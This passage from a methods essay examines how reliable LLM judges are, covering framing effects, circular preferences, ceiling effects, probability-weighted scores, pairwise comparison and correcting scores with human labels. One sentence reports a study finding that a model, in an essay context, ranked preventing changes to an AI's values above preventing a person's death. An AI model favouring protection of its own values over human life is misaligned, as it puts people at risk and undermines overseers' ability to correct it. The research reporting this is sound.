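- **A judgement constructed for the prompt.** As in Slovic's account of human preferences, there is no evaluation until someone puts the question, so a different prompt can produce a different order. Averaging more runs doesn't remove the difference.

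A judge may also combine these, with a fixed judgement about clear cases and a constructed one about close cases.

### Verdicts that survive both wordings

Economists have a similar problem with people whose choices depend on presentation. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, infer preferences from the people who would choose the same option under every presentation, or "frame". In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If making an option the default never turns anyone against it, the 40% would agree under either rule, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either rule. The other 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to share their data.

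The same calculation works for a judge. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs pass under a lenient wording and 50 pass under a strict one (the numbers are invented). If the wording pushes only one way, 50 outputs pass under both, 30 fail under both and 20 depend on the wording. The share of consistent outputs that pass is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 30} = 0.625$$

Goldin and Reck's method needs four assumptions, and they fit a judge unevenly:

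- **The frame doesn't change which answer is right.** Somebody who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season matters to the choice. Similarly, "is this good?" and "is this perfect?" are different questions, and an output can deserve a yes to only one of them.
- **The frames face comparable cases.** With people, this normally takes random assignment. A judge can assess every output under both wordings, so the cases are identical.
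- **The frame pushes only one way.** No output passes under the strict wording and fails under the lenient one.
- **A choice that survives both frames is the preferred one.** For a judge, this means that a consistent verdict reports its actual evaluation.

The one-way assumption is doubtful for judges. The smallest Llama model in Hwang and colleagues' experiment contradicted itself on about two-thirds of texts, but about equally often in each direction, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

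Every row of this table is compatible with 70 passes under one wording and 50 under the other:

| Pass only under the strict wording | Pass only under the lenient wording | Pass under both | Fail under both | Consistent outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 66.7% |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 100.0% |

Without the one-way assumption, the totals show only that at least 62.5% of the consistent outputs pass. But a researcher with a judge can run every output under both wordings and see directly which row is true. With people, answering under one frame may affect the answer under the other, but separate prompts avoid this problem with a judge.

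Because of random variation, some outputs will still look consistent by luck. If an output passes in half of all runs, whatever the wording, a single pair of runs will give matching verdicts half the time. Only repeated runs can identify such outputs.

Outputs whose result depends on the wording may differ from the consistent ones, so the 62.5% pass rate may not apply to them. Goldin and Reck applied their method to a pension plan that 49% of employees joined when they had to sign up and 86% joined when enrolment was automatic. Among the consistent employees, 78% preferred to enrol. For the others, the estimate was 71% under one set of assumptions and 56% under another.

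When a language model acts as a judge, the outputs it rates inconsistently are probably the borderline ones. If its judgement is fixed and the wording only moves the pass mark, the 20 outputs lie between the marks set by the two wordings. Studying the judge further would not show whether they "really" pass, because that depends on where the user wants the mark to be.

### A steady judge can be steadily wrong

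The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences fails when the same bias operates under every frame. In Goldin and Reck's example, people choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever option is the default, although they would be better off waiting by their own long-term standards.

Removing a source of inconsistency can make LLM judges slightly less accurate. *Opening LLM Judges* tested fifty judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse of two answers looks better on the surface. Their verdicts matched the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers, which removes the effect of position, lowered agreement to 45.6%, because the position bias had been partly hiding a bias towards longer answers.

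### Forced choices and neutral answers

A forced choice always produces a preference, even if the model has none. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the value of lives saved in eleven countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

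Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format. That is plausible, but the model might also have a slight, stable lean that shows up only when it can't choose a neutral answer, just as a fine rating scale can reveal a difference that a coarse one hides. If the order of countries on the four-point scale stayed the same when the question was reworded, that would favour a slight lean, whereas a changed order would favour construction.

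In the same study, five models assessed 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each original letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models rated the letters on scales with four, five and six points, and the choice of scale significantly changed the average ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions. But the changes were small, as the averages on the three scales had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1.

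Khan and colleagues also compared rating the two letters separately with comparing them directly. The average preference differed significantly between the two methods on three of the six dimensions. Because these results are averages, they don't show whether a model put individual letters in a different order, so they can't distinguish a fixed judgement from a constructed one.

Neutral answers can also make a model look more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues compared the values that 24 models ranked highest in abstract questions with the values their choices favoured in detailed dilemmas. The result depended on where the models could answer "equal" or "depends":

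| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Mostly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row makes sense if the forced answers to the abstract questions included arbitrary choices as well as firm preferences. When neutral answers were allowed, they made up at least 48% of each model's responses to those questions, so much of the forced ranking may have been arbitrary.

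Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma, so those models' rankings rested on only a few choices. The collapse in correlation in the last row may therefore mean that there was too little left to rank, rather than that the models act against their stated values.

*Alignment Revisited* also found a gap between general principles and particular choices. The probability of following a principle differed between general and particular questions by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so *Alignment Revisited* excluded it from the comparison.

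Not all of these gaps are contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but it wouldn't steer a car into two people to save five. The general question didn't cover sacrificing two, and a person could reasonably accept one trade and refuse the other. A change in its answers to a dating question is harder to defend. When "Peter" had to choose a partner, the model picked the more attractive one, and when "Kate" had to choose, it picked the one with the higher income. The model cited compatibility in its explanation and didn't mention gender.

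### Preferences that go round in a circle

A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its verdicts form a circle, and no ranking of the three answers fits them all. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such circles in comparisons of chatbot answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, circles appeared for 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that rated Hingmire and colleagues' fifteen topics, circles appeared for 21% to 23% of instructions, however much the chatbots differed in quality.

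Random error can produce circles even if the judge has a perfectly stable order underneath. Suppose the underlying order is A, B, C and each comparison independently matches it with probability $p$. A circle appears if only the comparison of A and C goes wrong, or if it is the only one that goes right:

$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

This gives circles in 4.75% of cases when each comparison is right 95% of the time, 9% when it is right 90% of the time, and 25% when the judge chooses at random. GPT-4-Turbo's results therefore look like a stable order with errors in roughly 4% to 9% of comparisons, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's are not far from random. This estimate is rough, since real errors are more likely when the answers are similar and may not be independent.

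Averaging helped, as it should if the judgement is noisy. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no circles in GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates for twenty chatbots, which combined results from many instructions and both orders of the answers. But the win rates weren't fully consistent with each other, and the ranking still depended on which chatbot the others were compared with.

Other studies also find large differences between judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that circular preferences are common and worse in weaker judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found rates of circular preference of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. That test leaves out trios in which the first two verdicts rule out a circle, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's.

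Some definitions of inconsistency are too strict. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. A stable judge could easily produce this pattern. If it evaluates A, B and C at 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62, and treats any difference smaller than 0.10 as a tie, only A and C are far enough apart not to tie.

### When noise isn't enough

Circles aren't the only sign that a single order doesn't fit. Statistical models of noisy choice usually give each item a hidden score, add random noise to it, and assume that the item with the higher total wins. As *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains, such models satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Writing $p_{ij}$ for the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, if $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, then

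$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$$

For example, if a judge prefers A to B in 70% of runs and B to C in 80%, it should prefer A to C in at least 80%. A figure of 60% would break this rule, even though the majority preferences would not form a circle.

*Multiple latent orderings* tested whether sampling noise could explain the inconsistencies in models' choices. After controlling for noise, the choices were still significantly intransitive in every combination of model and dataset. This is direct evidence against the idea that models' choices reflect a single order with random error, though it may not carry over to judgements of quality, since one of the datasets consists of moral dilemmas.

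The title suggests an alternative, that a judge may have stable evaluations of each criterion but no stable way of combining them. In an invented example, a judge ranks A, B and C, giving most weight to accuracy in a third of its runs, to clarity in another third and to brevity in the rest. The resulting orders are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each order is coherent, but overall A beats B in two-thirds of runs, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. More runs would only make this cycle clearer.

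### Do a model's choices add up to a set of values?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim of stability. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and fitted a hidden score, or utility, to each outcome. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that these utilities were more coherent in larger models and stayed stable under translation, rephrasing and new option labels. We would expect these results if the models' judgements were noisy but fixed.

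Trhlik and colleagues repeated the exercise with five models and fifty outcomes, but sometimes made the choice part of a larger task: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings of all fifty outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 across these contexts, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When the task was an essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It didn't do this for any region when it was asked the question on its own.

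The correlation can be high even though many outcomes change rank, because a long list with many large gaps between outcomes will have a stable overall order. Nuclear war, for example, is ranked as worse than losing a little money in any context. The ranking is less stable among similar outcomes. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71.

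The distances between outcomes were also unstable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated "exchange rates" by dividing one utility by another. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure probably exaggerates the instability a little, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest, and a ratio varies widely when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

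Ordinary noise doesn't explain the effect of context. In a related experiment on rankings of countries, changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. About 5% of tests would be significant by chance at the threshold the researchers used.

Context may be more than a frame. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits the post or what it predicts the user wants, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. If the task changes which answer is appropriate, a different answer needn't be inconsistent.

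A model's choices can also be orderly without affecting how it acts elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether measured utilities affect what a model does, rather than assume that they do.

### Reading the evaluation from inside

If a fixed judgement exists, researchers may be able to find it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that rated texts from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about them. The models used some of the same components in their middle and later layers for both formats. The researchers interpret these as a shared evaluator, with separate components turning its result into a number or a word.

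To test this, they recorded the shared components' activations during a prompt that led to a rating of 5. They then inserted those activations into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally lead to "no". If the components carry the evaluation in a form that both formats can use, the answer should change to "yes".

In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. It changed much less often in the other models. Across all models, it changed in more than half of cases in only 7 of the 24 combinations of model and task with a result, and five of those seven involved Qwen2.5-7B. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the components that produce the final word, but they acknowledge that the evaluation itself might depend on the format in those cases. The evidence for a shared evaluation is therefore good in Qwen2.5-7B and mixed in the other models.

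*Opening LLM Judges* trained probes, small statistical models that predict something from activations, on some of the human labels in LLMBar. The probes matched human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the averaged verdicts of the fifty judges. Part of the probes' accuracy came from learning that shorter answers tended to be better, since a rule based on length alone reached 80%. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

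So the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) likewise reports that a model's activations and its written answers give different information about whether a document is relevant to a search. But a probe learns from human-supplied labels, so it can find information that the model never used to reach a verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* makes this distinction and doesn't claim to have found the judgement behind the verdict.

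Reading the activations also lost its advantage when judges scored one answer at a time. On two benchmarks with human scores, it worked no better than taking the judge's written score. Changing the activations altered the result a little over halfway through the network in pairwise judging, but in the last tenth in single-answer scoring, close to where the model produces the number.

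## How should ratings be collected and analysed so that the scale does not decide the result?

The most useful precaution is to repeat the analysis on a second scale and report what changes. A comparison between two systems still holds if both systems' scores shift by the same amount. It may not hold if scores reach the top of the scale, if they are converted to pass or fail, or if they shift more for good texts than for bad ones. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, and correcting the judge's scores with human labels both help, but each has drawbacks.

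### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

Suppose chatbot A deserves an average of 3.0 and chatbot B an average of 3.4. A judge that scores everything half a point too high gives them 3.5 and 3.9, so the gap is still 0.4. If the judge overrates only A by half a point, the scores are 3.5 and 3.4, and A wrongly ranks first. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the same distinction in its simulations, where a constant bias cancels out in a comparison but a bias specific to one group doesn't.

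A constant shift still matters if there is a pass mark. If the pass mark is 3.5, neither chatbot deserves to pass, but both pass when the judge adds half a point to each score.

A judge's shift often varies with quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared judges with human graders on 977 Brazilian exam essays, scored from 0 to 1000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human graders and the strongest fifth 216 points below, so the gap between the two groups was 278 points narrower than in the human scores. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because an essay with a very low human score was sometimes unlucky with its grader, and any second rater would tend to score it higher. But a judge that compresses the scale will make a real improvement look smaller than it is, and this won't show up in a correlation with human scores.

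### A gap that vanishes at the top

A ceiling is an extreme case of a shift that varies with quality. In this invented example, chatbot B is better than chatbot A by 0.6 points on both hard and easy questions, but the scale stops at 5:

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, if the scale had no top | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| B, if the scale had no top | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, on a 1–5 scale | 3.4 | 5.0 |
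| B, on a 1–5 scale | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.0 |

On easy questions, the two chatbots now look equally good. To test whether B's advantage depends on difficulty, a researcher might subtract the gap on easy questions from the gap on hard ones, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is 0 without a ceiling and 0.6 with one, so the apparent effect of difficulty comes from the scale.

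This assumes that responses given the top score of 5 can still differ in the quality being rated. If a 5 means "excellent essay", they can, because some excellent essays are better than others and the scale doesn't record the difference. But two solutions that are both "fully correct" deserve the same score, so a scale on which 5 means that loses no information about correctness by giving them both a 5.

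The simplest check is to report how many scores are at the maximum. GPT-5-mini, for instance, gave most answers the top score on a 0–5 scale, which makes good answers hard to tell apart. Harder questions or a more demanding top label would help somewhat.

Researchers can also correct for a ceiling with a Tobit model, which treats a score at either end of the scale as "this or beyond". *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this with people's attitudes to policy risks. In its first study, almost nobody gave the top answer to a question about a research budget, and the correction changed the estimated effect only from 0.12 to 0.13. In the second, the treatment raised the share of top answers by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the corrected effects were larger than the uncorrected ones. The correction usually assumes that the hidden values follow a bell curve, which would be hard to defend for a judge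 that gives one of the same two scores most of the time.

Scores near the top of the scale also have more room to fall than to rise, so almost any change to the prompt could appear to lower them. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked whether this explained why judges gave lower scores after seeing an earlier score. It wasn't the whole explanation, because although the drops tended to be larger near the top, scores elsewhere still fell by an average of 0.23 points.

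Difference-in-differences is problematic for rating scales even without a ceiling effect. Yamauchi (2020) points out in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* that the difference between two ordinal answers isn't well defined, because nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Percentages have a similar problem. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The share of the gain that failed to carry over was 78.5% when measured in percentage points, but 60.0% when measured as the share of remaining errors removed. The gain was smaller on real data by either measure, but how much smaller depends on the measure.

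### When averaging reverses the order

Averaging whole-number ratings can also put two systems in the wrong order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove this in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, using ideas from economics. They represent how good a text seems to a rater as a number, called a utility, and treat the rating as that number rounded up to the next whole score.

Suppose each system writes two texts:

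| | Utilities | Average utility | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

The rater prefers X on average, but Y gets the higher rating because rounding adds 0.9 to each of its texts and nothing to X's. In general, if $u$ is the utility and $r$ is the amount that rounding adds, the order reverses when

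$$E[u_X] - E[u_Y] < E[r_Y] - E[r_X]$$

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.9. Rounding to the nearest score can cause the same problem. The amount added is always less than one point, so only systems less than a point apart can swap places. With many texts of varied quality, rounding will usually affect both systems about equally, so reversals should be rare unless the systems are close, as they often are when a new system is only slightly better than the old one.

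Averaging ratings creates a problem besides rounding, because it assumes that the steps between points on the scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption, and only one justified it.

An analyst can compare two systems without assuming that the scale's steps are equal. For each score above the lowest, the analyst calculates the share of each system's texts that received at least that score. If one system has the larger share at every such score, it also has the higher average however the steps are spaced. If each system has the larger share at some scores, which one has the higher average depends on the spacing.

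Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, along with examples of the best and worst possible outputs so that all raters share the same end points. A continuous scale may help less with LLM judges, which tend to give the same few numbers even when they can use decimals. Examples of the best output are also hard to supply for open-ended tasks such as writing stories, where good outputs differ widely.

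For such tasks, they propose having people read samples from two systems and estimate the probability that they would prefer one to the other. When they tested this on stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, the results matched all five preferences they expected, while average ratings on a 1–5 scale matched two. However, the two methods differ in more than the averaging, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from the scale.

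### When the judge changes

Changing the judge can have the same effect as changing the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional bonds with them, scored the same conversations with two judges. The two judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), but the worst chatbot's score was 7.1 times the best one's with the first judge and 2.4 times with the second.

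The second judge rarely gave a 0, and its average rating was 0.66 points higher. A constant shift of that size could explain the change in the ratio. If two chatbots score 0.20 and 1.42, adding 0.66 to both reduces the ratio from 7.1 to 2.4. But the average rose more in the control conversations, by 0.92 points, which shrank or reversed many of their differences from the test conversations. In one set of 24 statistical tests, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second. *CoMPASS* therefore treats the order of the chatbots as its main finding and the sizes of the effects as specific to the first judge.

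A better judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem, partly because which judge is better depends on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four datasets. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a more general set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference. Even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

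Nor does it help much to let one judge vote several times. Yang and colleagues found that a Qwen3 judge's errors on LLMBar had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that $K$ correlated votes are worth is

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04. With five votes instead of one, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy went from 46.3% to 48.2%. (Independent votes would have lowered it to about 43%, since a majority vote makes a judge worse if it is usually wrong.) Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

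When judges use a rating scale differently, a plain average gives more weight to those whose scores are further apart. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of one judge that uses all five scores and another that uses only 3, 4 and 5. To avoid this weighting, the paper uses a statistical model to estimate a hidden quality for each text from each judge's pattern of scores, and compares judges on those estimates.

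The judge may also change without the user's knowledge. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five providers make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, a model accessed under the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model.

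Users can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed set of texts every time they use the judge. If those scores have changed, the user needs to score this month's chatbot and last month's with the same judge before comparing them.

### Use all of the judge's probabilities

Another remedy is the probability-weighted average score that Girrbach and colleagues used. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether it is better than the single most likely score. Four judges scored pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 9, one answer at a time. This is how often the better answer got the higher score on a benchmark called RewardBench, with ties counting as half:

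| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Average, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Average, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Across all their tests, including pairwise ones, the average did better in 92 of 120 cases.

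Using the average score instead of the most likely one helps mostly by breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied in 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie otherwise counts as half a point, breaking ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, it adds 6.7 of 7.1 points.

A finer scale was not a substitute for averaging the model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The accuracy of the average scores fell by 1.3 percentage points, to 86.7%.

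Step-by-step reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging over the judge's score distribution because it concentrates the probability on one score. If the written explanation supports a 7, for example, almost all the probability falls on 7. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was about 10% of the scale's width without reasoning and about 4% with it. But the judges tested were older models that wrote only brief explanations, so the result may not hold for newer models that reason at length. In Jo and colleagues' more recent experiment, extra reasoning made scores slightly less sensitive to the scale.

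Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities, but a user can approximate the probability-weighted average by running the prompt several times at temperature 1 and averaging the scores. If the standard deviation of single scores is 10% of the scale's width, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 3% of the width, but costs ten times as much as a single run. Both kinds of average still depend on the scale.

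### Compare texts instead of scoring them

Pairwise comparison avoids the rating scale, and a researcher who still needs a score for each text can calculate one with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the texts' hidden scores. If the scores differ by 1, the higher text should win about 73% of comparisons. The hidden scores have no maximum, so good texts don't pile up at the top. But adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural level and can't show whether a text is good enough.

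*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to measure fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. When models scored texts directly from 1 to 9, the scores bunched heavily. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparison gave better measurements than these direct scores. But averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, matched or beat pairwise comparison, even though the human standard was itself a set of pairwise comparisons and might have favoured the pairwise method.

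Licht and colleagues also trained small models on human comparisons. With as few as 1,000 labelled pairs, these could match or beat much larger prompted models, so training is worth considering for projects that will score a large number of texts.

Pairwise comparison takes more model calls than scoring. The 935 advertisements form 436,645 possible pairs. The human comparisons in the dataset covered only 9,489 of these, about 2%, or roughly twenty comparisons per advertisement. A judge would need 18,978 calls to compare those pairs in both orders, but only 935 to score each advertisement once.

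Judges need to see each pair of texts in both orders because they favour certain positions, and how the user combines the two results can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose a judge gives text A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. Converting each probability to a verdict gives each text one win, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 65%, so A wins. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B with a three-option prompt, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

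The best method also depends on the judge. Without reasoning, GPT-4o did better on RewardBench when it chose between two answers (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores (79.3%) than when choosing (68.6%).

Pairwise results can also mislead. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a chatbot that wins 60% of comparisons may still be the worse one if it is dangerously wrong in the other 40%.

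### Ask narrower questions

Instead of asking a judge for one overall score, the researcher can ask several yes-or-no questions and add up the answers. Ten questions produce a total from 0 to 10 without the judge choosing a number. Jo and colleagues found that their rubrics didn't reduce scale sensitivity, but the judge still chose an overall score.

Yes-or-no questions still have a threshold, and a judge can set it in the wrong place. MagicSchool, which provides AI tools to schools, uses 21 automatic pass/fail checks on matters such as student safety and tone. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the failures these checks flagged were real. The company then chose a judge separately for each check, softened the criteria, and flagged an output only when it failed a check on every one of several runs. After these changes, 49% of the flagged failures were real,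 and the checks still caught every example in a set of deliberately terrible outputs. Terrible outputs are easy to catch, however, so the checks may now miss more of the subtle failures.

Judges also make errors on narrow questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge that checked responses against a list of required points was wrong 4.72% of the time. The responses repeated the points word for word, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

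### Turn the scale around

If a judge favours high numbers, a researcher can have it rate each text on both the usual scale and a reversed one, where 1 is the best score and 5 the worst, then convert the reversed score back and average the two. If a text deserves a 3 and the judge tends to write a number half a point too high, the text gets 3.5 on both scales. The reversed score converts back to 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and the average of 3.5 and 2.5 is 3.

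The method removes a preference for certain numbers but not leniency. A lenient judge rates every text closer to "good", whichever number that is, so its errors have the same sign on both scales and don't cancel. The average is also inaccurate when one of the two scores reaches the end of the scale.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the description of each level the same, then measured how far agreement fell compared with repeating the original prompt. Agreement did not improve in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The drop appeared on a ten-point scale as well as on five-point ones, and its size varied between judges.

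Researchers can average over different wordings in the same way, but they need more than two or three. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, even three wordings give an imprecise estimate of how much the wording matters.

### Correct the scores with human labels

None of these methods shows whether the judge's scores are right. If human ratings are the standard, the user can have people rate a random sample and correct the judge's average for each system:

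$$\text{corrected average} = \text{judge's average on all texts} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, warn that uncorrected judge scores can reverse a ranking, and recommend calibrating the judge on a small trusted sample. Suppose a judge gives chatbot A an average of 4.2 and chatbot B an average of 4.0. In the sample, people rate A's answers 0.4 points lower than the judge does and B's answers 0.1 points higher. Correcting for these differences gives averages of 3.8 for A and 4.1 for B, which puts B ahead.

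A small sample of labels may be too few to distinguish the corrected gap of 0.3 from zero. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap's margin of error is about ±0.31 with 50 labels per chatbot and about ±0.16 with 200. Statistical models can sometimes reduce the number of labels needed. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that a few labelled examples brought six judges closer to human raters.

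The sample of texts that people label must be random. If they label only the texts that the judge scored lowest, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The sample must also include texts from every system in the comparison, since a correction learned from one system may not fit another.

Comparisons of model and human ratings should also cover the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a model judge and one human rater score computer code before and after an AI had cleaned it up. Both nearly always preferred the cleaned-up version, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Most of the disagreement was about how bad the original code was. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show which of them was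 wrong.

An easier check is to have the judges rate texts of known quality. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers known to be right or wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. The right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap roughly doubled to 3.30. A chatbot that averages 3.9 from judges who cannot see the correct answer might therefore be right every time.

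### A short procedure

Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a scale that matches the quality, repeating the analysis on other scales, and checking agreement with suitable human labels. Those recommendations fit into four steps:

1. **Choose a scale that fits the quality.** A quality that runs from absent to present, such as toxicity, needs a scale without negative numbers. The prompt should explain what both ends mean. A scale from 0 to 5 is a reasonable first choice, although its advantage over others is small. If a trial run puts most texts at the maximum, change the labels or the scale before the real comparison.
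2. **Score the same texts on a second scale.** Run at least one scale twice as well, to see how much changes by chance.
3. **Report how many verdicts change.** A verdict is whatever the user will act on, such as which system is better or which comments to remove. Also report the share of scores at the maximum and the share at or above each score.
4. **Publish the prompt and the range.** Include the exact model, the date, the temperature and the raw scores. Yang and colleagues add the number of answers that the software couldn't read and what it did with them. In their own experiment on debates between judges, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A, and nobody could tell afterwards how often this had happened.

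The user should choose the scales and the rule for reaching a verdict before seeing the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) warns that researchers can adjust the prompt or output format until they get the result they want. As the title suggests, one protection is to fix the analysis in advance and run it on the next model once it is released.

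### Comparing two topic models

Suppose a researcher has two topic models, each with fifty topics from the same collection, and wants to know which has the more coherent topics. Coherence runs from absent to present, so a 0–5 scale fits. The second scale is the conventional 1–3, which also allows a comparison with earlier papers. These are invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
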